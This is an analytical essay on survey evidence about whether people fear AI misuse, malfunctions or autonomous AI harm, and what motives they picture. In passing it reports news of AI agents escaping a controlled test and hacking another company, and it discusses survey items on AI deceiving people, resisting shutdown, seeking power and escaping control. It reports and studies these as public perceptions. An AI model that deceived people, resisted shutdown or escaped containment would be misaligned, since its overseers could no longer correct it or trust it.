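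Some of Pew's codes fit the five pictures fairly well. The 11% who wrote about bad purposes were describing misuse, and the 3% who wrote about mistakes, including the false statements that chatbots invent, were describing something close to accident. But these people were explaining why AI is risky for society, not how it might kill large numbers of people. A reply about scams, for example, counts as misuse even though it doesn't describe a catastrophe. So we can't infer from the 11% for misuse and the 9% for takeover which one people think is more likely to lead to disaster.

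The coding of replies does not distinguish between malice, rebellion and indifference. This is reasonable for a survey about risks in general, and the replies may not have supported a finer division.

These remain Pew's latest figures from answers in people's own words. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* describes a newer Pew poll in which job replacement is the main fear, but mentions no new answers of this kind. A fear can rank very differently when people choose it from a list, so the newer result doesn't show that worry about jobs has overtaken worry about laziness since 2025.

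### What "taking over" can mean

Coders have to interpret a reply before they can consider what motive, if any, it attributes to AI. Kennedy and colleagues quote a teacher in her forties who listed skills such as curiosity and critical thinking as "human traits that I believe AI is slowly taking over from us". A program that searched for "taking over" would count her among those who fear a machine takeover. But her complaint was that children would let AI do their thinking, and Kennedy and colleagues rightly put her reply under lost abilities.

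Kennedy and colleagues illustrate the worry about human control with a reply from a man in his sixties, who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He describes lawmakers failing to keep up with a fast-changing technology, not an AI acting against anyone's wishes. Some of the 8% coded as "no control over AI" may have meant this, while others may have meant a machine that ignores its off switch. The 17% is therefore too broad to measure how many people fear autonomous harm.

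None of the replies Kennedy and colleagues quoted describes an AI that seizes power. The Cambridge survey published one that might: "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". A coder sorting answers into the five pictures would have to decide where to put this one.

The coder would first ask who starts the harm, which the phrase "takes over" leaves unclear. AI is the subject of the verb, which points to autonomous harm, but people also say that email took over from letters without meaning that email intended to.

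If the coder still decides that the AI acts on its own, coding the motive as malice would require some sign of ill will, such as "because it hates us". Rebellion would require a sign that the AI resents or rejects being controlled. The words "lose control" are not such a sign, because they refer to people's control over their own lives, not over the machine. Indifference would require another goal that matters more to the AI than people do, such as running the economy as efficiently as possible. The respondent mentioned none of these, and the answer is compatible with all three motives.

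A codebook would therefore need a category for "motive not stated", which would include this answer. Otherwise coders would have to guess the motive, and their guesses would appear in the results as public opinion. Two coders who used the category whenever a reply gave no motive would probably agree on nearly every reply. Their agreement would show that the rule was clear, but it wouldn't show what motives people had in mind.

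A larger survey would help only a little. The 9% in Pew's survey is about 136 replies. If 30 of those mentioned a motive, the margin of error on the share naming malice rather than another motive would be up to 18 points either way. Those 30 people might also be unusual, since people who volunteer a motive have probably thought about the subject more than those who write "AI will take over".

A follow-up question would reveal more. When someone says that AI might take over, an interviewer can ask what they mean, and an online survey can show another empty text box. The wording needs care because "Why would the AI do that?" implies that the AI has a reason, and people who had never thought about it may make one up to be helpful. "How would that come about?" lets people describe a hateful machine, a careless engineer or a gradual series of choices to use AI for convenience.

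## Do people expect the harm to come from users, malfunctions or the machine itself?

More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll in which 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

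Quinnipiac published these results on 30 September 2026. Its pollsters had questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, an article in a partisan outlet that relays agency reports. That margin applies to each percentage by itself. For the gap between two answers to the same question, the formula is

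1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. A margin of 3.5 points means that the sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 784 people. With that number for n, the formula gives 0.063, so the true lead of misuse probably lies between 13 and 25 points. The people without an opinion couldn't have reversed it either. If all 12% had chosen the agents, humans would still have led by 52% to 45%.

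The pollsters offered only these two answers, so people who expect a malfunction had no obvious choice. Some may have chosen the agents, because an agent that misreads an instruction and shuts down a hospital is still acting autonomously. Others may have blamed the humans who built it, or given no opinion. The 52% is therefore a fairly good measure of how many people put misuse first, but the 33% who chose the agents include an unknown number who had accidents in mind.

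Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The result doesn't quite support this, because it shows that more people consider misuse the greater worry, but not how much greater they consider it.

### Why two polls give different impressions

About a week before Quinnipiac's poll, YouGov asked Americans about both worries for CBS News without making them choose between the two. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry people will use the models to harm others. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

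Both polls put misuse ahead, but they give very different impressions of how common the fear of autonomous harm is. A third of adults chose it in Quinnipiac's poll, while more than half worried about it in the CBS News poll. Both results can be right, because Quinnipiac made people choose between harms and CBS News asked about each one separately. If every adult rated their worry about misuse at 9 out of 10 and their worry about autonomous harm at 8, they could all say they worried about both when asked separately, but if they had to choose, 100% would pick misuse and 0% autonomous harm.

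If more than 50% of adults worry about AI acting on its own and only 33% call it their greater concern, a rough estimate is that at least 17% worry about it but don't put it first. Some of that difference may come from the wording. CBS News asked about harm to "people", which could include a chatbot giving one person dangerous advice, while Quinnipiac asked about harm to "humanity".

A forced choice can also make people look more worried than they are. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% of adults were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but only 14% did not choose between humans and agents. So at least 11% of adults named one of the two as the greater concern even though they were not very worried about human survival. They may have had smaller harms in mind, or they may have picked an answer only because they were asked.

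Journalists could cite the CBS News poll to report that Americans fear rogue machines, or the Quinnipiac poll to report that they fear what other people will do with AI.

### A summer of news about agents

When these polls took place, autonomous agents had been in the news for weeks. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions the incident in reporting on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac also introduces its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents.

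This news may have raised the share who chose the agents. If it did, misuse still led by 19 points despite the news. But the news could also have raised the share who chose misuse, since people who read that agents can break into a company may conclude that criminals will soon order them to do it.

An earlier poll with the same question could help to settle this, but Quinnipiac gives an earlier figure only for its question about daily life, not for the choice between humans and agents. In September, 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March (Quinnipiac University, 2026). That difference is well within the margin of error, so the summer's events didn't make people noticeably gloomier about AI in daily life, though they could still have changed what people think about disasters.

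An older CBS News question about misuse concerns a different kind of harm. In March 2025, 50% of adults were very concerned and 38% somewhat concerned about people using AI to create false or misleading information, pictures and videos (CBS News, 2025). Someone who worries about fake videos doesn't necessarily worry that terrorists will use AI to kill people, so comparing the combined 88% with a result from September 2026 would not show whether fear of misuse has risen or fallen.

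### Which people do they fear?

The category "humans" includes terrorists, criminals, foreign armies, a respondent's own government and the companies that make AI. CBS News evidently asked about one of these groups, because its video *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

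Many Americans also distrust AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies and developers encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or to make tasks simpler. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

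Some of the 52% may therefore have been thinking of a technology company rather than a terrorist. Whether the harm counts as misuse depends on what the company does. A company that uses AI to crush its rivals and control an economy is doing harm on purpose, while one that replaces its staff to save money knows that they will suffer but isn't trying to make them suffer.

Carelessness is even harder to classify. Someone who read about OpenAI's escaped agents may think the company should have built a better test environment. That person blames people, but those people didn't use AI to do harm, so Quinnipiac's wording doesn't fit. The other answer fits better because the agents did the hacking, but it leaves out the people this respondent blames. Worry about carelessness is probably common. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents were worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to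 prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, though they could have had any source of harm in mind.

Surveys need to ask separately who or what starts the harm and who is responsible for it. A driver whose brakes fail hasn't attacked anybody, but a garage that ignored a warning about the brakes is partly at fault. Quinnipiac's question combines the two whenever a respondent thinks of the AI's makers.

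### How likely and how bad

People who say they are "more concerned" about one danger may think it more likely or think it worse. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked about likelihood and severity separately. In October 2023 they showed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts the same 18 scenarios, one at a time and in random order. Respondents used one slider to estimate how likely each scenario was in the next decade or two, from 0% to 100%, and another to rate its impact on society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

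The researchers sorted the scenarios into seven classes: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. The three that matter most here contain eight scenarios:

| Class | What happens in the scenario | Who or what starts the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Terrorists use AI to create a biological or chemical weapon | People |
| Misuse | Terrorists use AI to create autonomous weapons | People |
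| Misuse | AI enables major cyberattacks on civilian targets | Unclear |
| Accident | People can no longer tell what is true, for example because they trust an AI's wrong answers | Errors by the AI and people's trust in it |
| Accident | An AI that protects public safety malfunctions, and many people die | A malfunction |
| Existential | AI overtakes the world's governments and rules in a way most people reject | The AI |
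| Existential | Civilisation collapses, for example because people lose control of an automated food supply | Unclear |
| Existential | AI leads to human extinction | Not stated |

These classes don't correspond neatly to users, malfunctions and the machine itself. The cyberattack scenario is classed as misuse, but its example describes an AI infiltrating computer systems "to execute destructive plans" and mentions no human attacker. The existential class is defined by how bad the outcome is rather than by its source. Only the scenario about governments clearly describes an AI that acts on its own, and the researchers gave that AI no motive.

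Other classes also include harm from users and malfunctions. In one economic scenario, automated trading systems crash the stock market because they have too much power and too little oversight, which is close to an accident. In a geopolitical scenario, an adversary spreads fake videos to destabilise a country, which is misuse. A low score for the accident class would therefore not prove that people dismiss accidents.

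Gruetzemacher and colleagues express the differences between groups and classes as coefficients from a statistical model. They don't state the scale, but models of this kind normally use log-odds. On that scale, a coefficient b would move a rating of 50 to

100 / (1 + e^(−b))

A coefficient of 0 would leave the rating at 50. The table shows the main results converted in this way, each starting from 50.

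| Comparison | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Voters compared with experts, all scenarios | 0.306 (50 becomes 58) | 0.649 (50 becomes 66) |
| Existential risks compared with other risks, both groups | −1.489 (50 becomes 18) | 0.958 (50 becomes 72) |
| Voters' extra weight on misuse, compared with experts | 0.319 (50 becomes 58) | 0.595 (50 becomes 64) |

Voters thought the dangers were more likely and much more damaging than experts did. Both groups considered existential risks far less likely than the rest but far worse if they happened. This could help explain Quinnipiac's result. Someone who thinks a terrorist attack is likely and an AI takeover is unlikely may well worry more about the attack, even if a takeover would be worse. Quinnipiac didn't ask about likelihood and severity separately, so this is a guess.

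The last row of the table shows that the gap between voters and experts was larger for misuse than for other risks. It doesn't show that voters thought misuse more likely or more damaging than every other danger. The evidence is stronger for impact than for likelihood, where the difference is barely statistically significant. Voters also thought existential risks more likely than experts did, with a coefficient of 0.656, so concern about misuse had not replaced concern about existential risks.

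Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't settle whether experts or voters are closer to the truth. Experts may be complacent, since some help build the technology, or voters may be reacting to an emotive subject such as terrorism. The scenarios make the second explanation plausible. Two of the three misuse scenarios mention terrorists, and their victims are civilians in airports, stadiums or large crowds. The accident scenarios include disease detection, self-driving vehicles and people who believe things a chatbot made up. If voters had read about a malfunction that released a deadly virus, they might have rated accidents just as highly.

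The answers also suggest that voters see these dangers as connected. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think geopolitical dangers likely, and those who thought geopolitical dangers likely tended to expect catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation. Experts treated these dangers as more independent. Voters may believe that terrorists or hostile states could start something that grows into a disaster. But some people may just give high ratings to every question, which would produce the same correlations.

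Respondents could choose to accelerate AI development, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters were more likely than experts to want it slowed or paused. But voters also saw more danger in every area, so this difference doesn't show that their extra worry about misuse made them want to slow down.

Neither sample was ideal. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, but only 1.5% took part, and they may be more or less worried about AI than the rest. The voters came from an online platform. After excluding four who failed every attention check, the researchers weighted the other 396 to match registered voters, which made the sample only about as precise as a random one of 141 people, with a margin of error of 8 points. The survey is also three years old. Since then, the share of Americans who name AI as a possible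 cause of extinction has risen steeply in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, so voters today might consider existential risks more likely.

### What 86% believed about accidents

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours regulating AI, announced that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. This figure can't be compared with the 52% who chose misuse in Quinnipiac's poll, because Quinnipiac made people choose between two sources of harm, while the institute's finding concerns only one.

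The 86% who agreed that AI "could" cause a catastrophe by accident may also include people who think this is very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully agree, even if they think a deliberate attack is a hundred times more likely.

To test how much the word "accidentally" affected the result, a pollster could randomly assign each voter one of three statements: the original, one saying that terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophic event, and one saying only that AI could cause such an event. If all three groups agreed at about the same rate, the 86% would reflect a general belief that AI is dangerous. If far fewer people agreed with the statement about terrorists, that would mean voters find accidents more plausible.

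The institute's other results can't replace that experiment. It also found that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, 10 points lower than the share who believed it could cause a catastrophic event. The size of the disaster could explain the difference, since a catastrophic event can be much smaller than the end of humanity.

Even the people who were thinking specifically of accidents may not all have pictured a malfunction. In everyday speech, an accident is something nobody meant to happen, and that includes the harm done by the AI that idles a power grid to cut costs. The 86% can therefore include people who pictured an AI indifferent to the harm it causes. The figure still supports the conclusion that most voters in 2023 thought an AI catastrophe was possible.

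A newer survey has a similar problem with the word "unintended". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes. This claim is stronger than the institute's because it is about what will happen, not just what could. But a harmful outcome can be much milder than a catastrophe, and it can be unintended whether the AI malfunctions or works perfectly.

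Agreement with one statement reveals little about the alternatives. In the same survey, 51.7% of respondents agreed that the unintended outcomes will be valuable. The two shares add up to 121.2%, so at least 21% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a new technology can have both good and bad surprises.

### Failures people can picture

People can often describe how an AI tool might fail in a situation they know. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave each of 960 people in the United States one of 24 scenarios about Waso, an imaginary chatbot that produces text and images. Many of the scenarios were based on real incidents. In one, Waso recommends a recipe with nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. In another, a journalist uses it to invent a fatal train accident.

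Each participant saw one scenario in one of two versions. Half read only what the person wanted from Waso, such as a nut-free recipe, and had to describe something that could go wrong. Their answers showed which failures come to mind. The other half also read what did go wrong and rated how likely something similar was in the real world, which showed which failures people find believable.

The failures people thought of were mostly errors by the machine, with 27.8% of answers describing poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% describing hallucination, in which a chatbot makes things up. Few people mentioned malicious use. But participants who read about a failure tended to find it more likely if it arose from how people used the tool. Everyone who read about students having the chatbot write their essays rated this as very likely, while only one person gave that rating to a chatbot that answers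 with gibberish.

Some of the failures that arose from use were malicious, but others came from lazy or careless people who meant no harm, such as a teacher who sends students the chatbot's feedback without reading it, or a lawyer who copies its research into court documents without checking it. This means fear of malfunctions and fear of misuse don't quite contradict each other here. Each version of a scenario also had only about 20 readers, so the results for a single scenario could easily change with different participants.

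Li and colleagues note that their design may have hidden some of the fear of misuse. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine using the chatbot themselves, and people who picture themselves looking for a recipe don't naturally think of someone else misusing the same tool. The sample was also unusual in that 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, which Li and colleagues contrast with 34% of American adults in a Pew study.

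The study also suggests that people can foresee a harm without a particular cause in mind. Participants tended to describe the same consequences whether or not they had read what the chatbot did wrong. For the friend with the allergy, both groups thought of physical injury, which could result from a wrong recipe or from a cook ignoring the chatbot's warning. Participants generally considered physical harms less likely than other kinds, which is another reason not to treat their answers as predictions of a deadly disaster.

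When participants said who should deal with the potential harms of generative AI, 48.9% mentioned governments and regulators, 46.7% mentioned AI companies, and only 11.6% mentioned users. These answers show that someone can expect the machine to make mistakes and still expect people to prevent them. Because the question was about solutions, the answers don't show that participants blamed governments for the failures.

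Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a much larger survey of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August 2025, found that two thirds don't trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it maliciously, and that there is too little control and regulation. These reasons don't clearly include an AI that acts on its own, although "control" could cover it.

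The ranking of these causes seems to depend on the size of the harm people have in mind. When asked whether AI is safe, people can draw on their own experience, and many have caught a chatbot in a mistake. Quinnipiac asked about harm to humanity, which nobody has experienced, so respondents had to imagine who would cause it, and there are far more historical examples of people using a new technology to kill each other than of a technology killing people by itself.

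## Do people think an AI would want to do harm?

In a Quinnipiac poll, a third of American adults said they were more concerned about autonomous agents harming humanity than about people using AI to do it. The question didn't specify why the agents would do harm. Malice and rebellion, taken literally, require an AI with a mind that can feel hatred or resentment, while indifference requires only a goal. For example, a chess program pursues the goal of winning, and hardly anyone thinks it dislikes its opponent.

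This makes mind attribution, the belief that an AI has feelings, intentions or experience, some evidence about motives, though it is better at ruling them out than at establishing them. Someone who is sure that no AI will ever feel anything can't consistently fear one that hates people. But someone who expects AI to have feelings may expect it to be kind, or to be dangerous for reasons other than malice, as a builder can pour concrete over an ants' nest without any ill will toward ants. So the share of people who think an AI could have feelings is an upper limit on the share who could literally be picturing malice or rebellion, and the true share may be far lower. This limit holds only if the belief is about future AI, because people who fear a disaster are often thinking of systems that don't exist yet.

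### Would an AI with feelings be more dangerous?

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, asking about both future AI minds and danger (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things, including pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view.

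Few respondents thought AI had reached this point, but most thought it might later. The table shows the median probability each group gave.

| An AI system with subjective experience... | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| existed at the time of the survey | 5% | 1% |
| will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The typical American in this survey thought an AI with feelings was more likely than not within the century, so only a minority would rule out malice and rebellion because they believe AI will lack a mind.

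Of the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. The statement only compares two kinds of AI, so these answers don't show that most Americans expect an AI with subjective experience to want to do harm. Someone who puts the risk at 1% for an AI without subjective experience and 2% for an AI with it should agree, and so should someone who puts the risks at 50% and 90%.

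People could also have several reasons for agreeing. Some may think an AI that can suffer might come to hate whoever makes it suffer, or resent being owned. Others may think it would fear being switched off and defend itself without ill will toward anyone. Still others may expect people to hesitate before switching off something that can feel pain.

Some respondents may also have imagined a more capable machine. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no task on the list for which most researchers thought this. If people believe that only a feeling AI could do such jobs, then "an AI with subjective experience" sounds to them like a cleverer AI, and they may fear its abilities rather than its feelings. The researchers were less inclined both to connect feelings with ability and to call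 such systems more dangerous, which fits this explanation, although they also differ from the public in many other ways.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether systems with subjective experience would behave more morally towards humanity, and found no consensus in either group. The public would probably have rejected this idea clearly if nearly everyone who saw danger had been picturing a spiteful machine. Feelings can make an AI capable of both sympathy and cruelty, so a person can consistently think that such a system would probably behave better and could also do worse, and the 59% therefore doesn't measure how many people expect malice.

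Strong majorities of both groups did think that such systems should have responsibilities, including treating others well, behaving honestly and answering for their actions. People don't usually assign duties to things that can't choose, so these respondents were apparently willing to regard a feeling AI as capable of doing wrong, as it would have to be to act out of malice or rebel. This doesn't mean that they expected it to do wrong.

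Only about 400 members of the public judged the statement about danger, because each respondent saw a random seven of fourteen statements about governance, risks and benefits. The margin of error is roughly 5 points. The public sample came from Prolific. The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* found that Prolific users see lower risks from AI than a nationally representative sample does, even after adjusting for demographic differences, so 59% may be somewhat low for the whole country. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. All the answers predate the news of rogue agents in the summer of 2026.

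### Regulation was more popular than a ban

The same respondents said what developers and governments should do about AI systems with subjective experience.

| Statement | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should start implementing safeguards now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
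| Governments should regulate immediately | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Governments should ban such systems | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Governments should never regulate such systems | 70% disagreed | 78% disagreed |

More of the public agreed than disagreed that developers should never build these systems, but more people opposed a government ban than supported one. People can think a company shouldn't do something without wanting the state to forbid it. The researchers opposed bans and were divided about immediate regulation, but they rejected never regulating even more often than the public did, so much of their disagreement with the public was about how soon and how strictly to regulate.

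These answers seem consistent with a public fear of machines that can feel, but concern for the machines would produce some of the same answers. Someone who worries that developers will create a being that suffers has good reason to support safeguards, regulation or a decision not to build it. The statement about safeguards didn't specify the risks or who would bear them. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate concern about harm to people from concern about harm to AI systems, or from general caution. Totals like these also don't show whether the people who saw more danger were the ones who wanted regulation.

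### What the AIMS survey asks about minds and threats

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, covers both existing and future AI. It began in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 the institute added a supplement with more questions about safety and about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the supplement's responses from 1,099 US adults, weighted to match the census. Three groups of questions concern motives.

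| Subject | What respondents answered |
|---|---|
| Sentience | "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist [...] are sentient?" |
| Intentions | To what extent current large language models have the capacity for "seeking power", "having their own motivations" and "deciding their own goals" |
| Threat | Agreement that "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally", and the same for people in the USA and for future generations |

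The questions about threat don't mention a motive, and "may be harmful" is weak enough to include accidental harm from a household appliance. The questions about intentions are much more relevant. Deciding its own goals and seeking power is most of what an AI would need to harm people out of indifference, while malice or rebellion would also require feelings.

Pauketat and colleagues asked about fourteen capacities and used factor analysis to find groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. They found three groups. Each question has a loading on each group, which is near 1 if the answers follow the group closely and near 0 if they hardly follow it. The table shows the loadings for six of the capacities.

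| Capacity | Self-direction | Feelings | Thinking and getting on with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| Having their own motivations | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Deciding their own goals | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Having feelings | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Experiencing emotions | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Being friendly with humans | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

People who thought chatbots sought power also tended to think they had their own motivations and goals. Whether they thought chatbots had feelings was largely unrelated. This is mild evidence that Americans can imagine an ambitious machine without emotions, as they would need to do to picture an AI that harms people out of indifference. If people associated power-seeking with anger and resentment, the two sets of beliefs would probably be more closely linked. But the factor loadings don't show how many people thought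 chatbots seek power, and respondents weren't thinking about a catastrophe in this part of the survey.

### More mind, less threat

Pauketat and colleagues found that people who attributed more mind to language models perceived less threat from AI and were less cautious about its development. They also trusted AI more and felt more positive about it. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if people feared AI because they thought it had a mind of its own.

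This is not strong evidence against malice and rebellion as common pictures of dangerous AI, because the measure of mind isn't neutral. The score averages fourteen capacities, and several of them are reassuring, such as upholding human values, keeping to goals that are safe for humans and being friendly. Only four are about self-direction: seeking power, having their own motivations, deciding their own goals and being self-aware. So a respondent who thinks of ChatGPT as a wise and friendly helper, and naturally sees little threat in it, gets a higher score for mind than someone who sees it as a schemer with no human values. A better test would compare perceived threat with answers to the self-direction questions alone. Pauketat and colleagues recommend research on how such capacities relate to fears about AI autonomy.

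The direction of the link is also unclear. People may rate AI's abilities higher because they like it, or be reluctant to say it has a mind because they feel threatened by it.

The result is also compatible with the survey in which 59% of the public thought that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous, although the two seem to conflict. The result compares people who see different amounts of mind in AI, while the survey question compares AI that has subjective experience with AI that doesn't. For example, suppose a woman is afraid of AI and thinks ChatGPT has no mind, while a man isn't afraid and thinks it has a little. The person who sees more mind in ChatGPT is less afraid, but both could agree that a future AI with real feelings would be more dangerous than one without.

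Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023 and were surprised by how much mind people attributed to AI. A summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, reports that mind perception, perceived threat and support for banning technologies related to AI sentience all rose significantly between those years. Mind perception and perceived threat therefore rose together overall, although individuals who saw more mind in AI tended to see less threat. ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds and could explain both increases if it impressed some people and alarmed others. The Sentience Institute advises caution about trends based on two rounds.

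Mind perception may have risen without more people thinking that AI can feel. In the 2023 supplement, the belief that existing AI is sentient was about as common as in 2021. The mind perception scale seems originally to have covered four capacities: experiencing emotions, having feelings, thinking analytically and being rational. People who had just seen a chatbot solve a homework problem could have raised the average by giving higher ratings only for analytical thinking and rationality. If so, the rise doesn't show whether people think AI can hate or resent, since that would require emotions and feelings.

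People who agreed that "Reality matches science fiction" perceived slightly more risk, but agreement was more strongly linked to trusting AI and feeling positive about it. Films about hostile robots evidently don't lead all their viewers to think of AI as hostile. Whether people thought that AIs should be subservient to humans had no clear connection with how much risk they perceived. If people wanted obedient machines because they feared a revolt, those who wanted them should have perceived more risk.

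### Do people know that AI can deceive and resist shutdown?

People may also base their picture of a dangerous AI on what they think existing systems can do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, covers two relevant abilities. The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, so the survey's questions deserve a close look, though that alone is no reason to dismiss the figures.

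Respondents estimated when AI would have each of a list of abilities, with answers from "already can" to "never". Just under half said AI can already deceive humans, and fewer said it can already act to prevent itself from being shut down. The survey treated "already can" as the correct answer for both. Many respondents also recognised that AI can't experience genuine emotions. The fieldwork ended on 5 October 2025. A year of news about misbehaving agents has followed, so more people may know about these abilities today.

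Neither behaviour reveals a motive. An AI might deceive people because a fraudster told it to, because flattery keeps users talking, because the truth would get in the way of its goal, or out of spite. Resistance to shutdown is consistent with both indifference and rebellion. A respondent who ticked "already can" for both abilities and denied that AI has emotions might see AI as indifferent, but the published totals don't show how many people gave that combination of answers.

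The survey asked how good a reason various risks were for not developing "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled professionals across many tasks. "Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways" ranked first, with 64% calling it a good reason and 20% a bad one. This wording comes close to describing indifference, because it mentions goals and harm but not hatred, although it would also fit an AI whose goal was to hurt people.

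The survey doesn't establish that two thirds of Americans picture an indifferent AI. The other five risks, including mass unemployment and concentration of wealth and power, scored between 59% and 63%, so respondents hardly distinguished between them. Majorities also accepted all seven benefits on the list as good reasons to develop the technology, from 57% for new institutions to 83% for curing diseases. Some people may simply have approved of most reasons they were shown. Respondents had also first read a description in which expert-level AI can "independently pursue complex goals", so even people who had never thought of an AI as having goals had been told it would have them.

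Bryson Gillette grouped respondents by how many of sixteen questions about AI's current abilities they answered correctly. In the highest-scoring group, 72% said that the possibility of AI pursuing goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to build expert-level AI, compared with 56% in the lowest. The gap was wider when the reason was possible extinction and the technology was superhuman AI, at 79% and 48%. People with high scores were also more likely to support stronger regulation. Bryson Gillette presents this as an effect of knowledge, but the comparison is partly circular, because respondents earned points for believing that AI already deceives people and resists shutdown. Someone who believed every alarming claim about AI would have got those questions right even if they knew little about the technology.

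### An AI that considers humans a threat

None of the surveys described so far asks people to choose between an AI that hates humans, one that resents them and one that doesn't care about them, though a less well-known poll may have. The closest thing here to a direct question about motives is a German survey's statement that in ten years AI "considers humans as a threat".

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 adults recruited to represent the German population. Each rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time on several measures, including how likely the statement was to come true and how much personal risk it involved. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) added ratings from 119 academic AI experts. The table gives average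 scores on a scale from −100 (will not happen, or low risk) to +100 (will happen, or high risk).

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +90.5 | +68.4 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +33.6 | +56.9 | +52.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 | +57.2 |
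| has its own consciousness | −10.7 | −51.7 | +51.0 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 | +39.3 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | +42.3 |
| acts according to moral concepts | −32.1 | +11.1 | +34.0 |

The public tended to think that AI would escape human control, but to doubt that it would be conscious or regard people as a threat. Each statement received about 230 ratings, so the gap of about 30 points is much too large to be chance. It suggests that many Germans think people could lose control of AI without it turning against them. They also doubted that AI would act morally, but that is as consistent with indifference as with malice. No statement on the list describes an AI with a will of its own. The closest is about independent decisions, which would also cover a program that turns down loan applications.

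The scores are averages, so they do not show how many people thought each statement would come true. On the six-point scale, an average of −11.6 could in principle arise with anywhere from 7% to 74% of respondents on the "will happen" side. It is also impossible to trace how individuals combined these beliefs, because each person rated just 15 statements. Only about 46 of the 1,100 respondents would have seen both the statement about control and the one about humans as a threat.

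Respondents also answered quickly, taking a median of under ten minutes to give 75 ratings and answer questions on personality and background. The destruction of humanity averaged −43.4 on a scale from negative to positive, so at least 28% of those who rated it must have chosen something better than the most negative answer. Some may have been careless, and others may have found the idea too far-fetched to take seriously. Brauner and colleagues describe the ratings as quick, intuitive evaluations and say they know little about the reasons behind them.

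Even a firm belief that AI will consider humans a threat only partly shows what motive a person attributes to it. A rebellious AI might see its operators as a threat because they restrain it, and an indifferent one because they could switch it off. A person could also agree with the statement without believing that AI would hate people or harm them.

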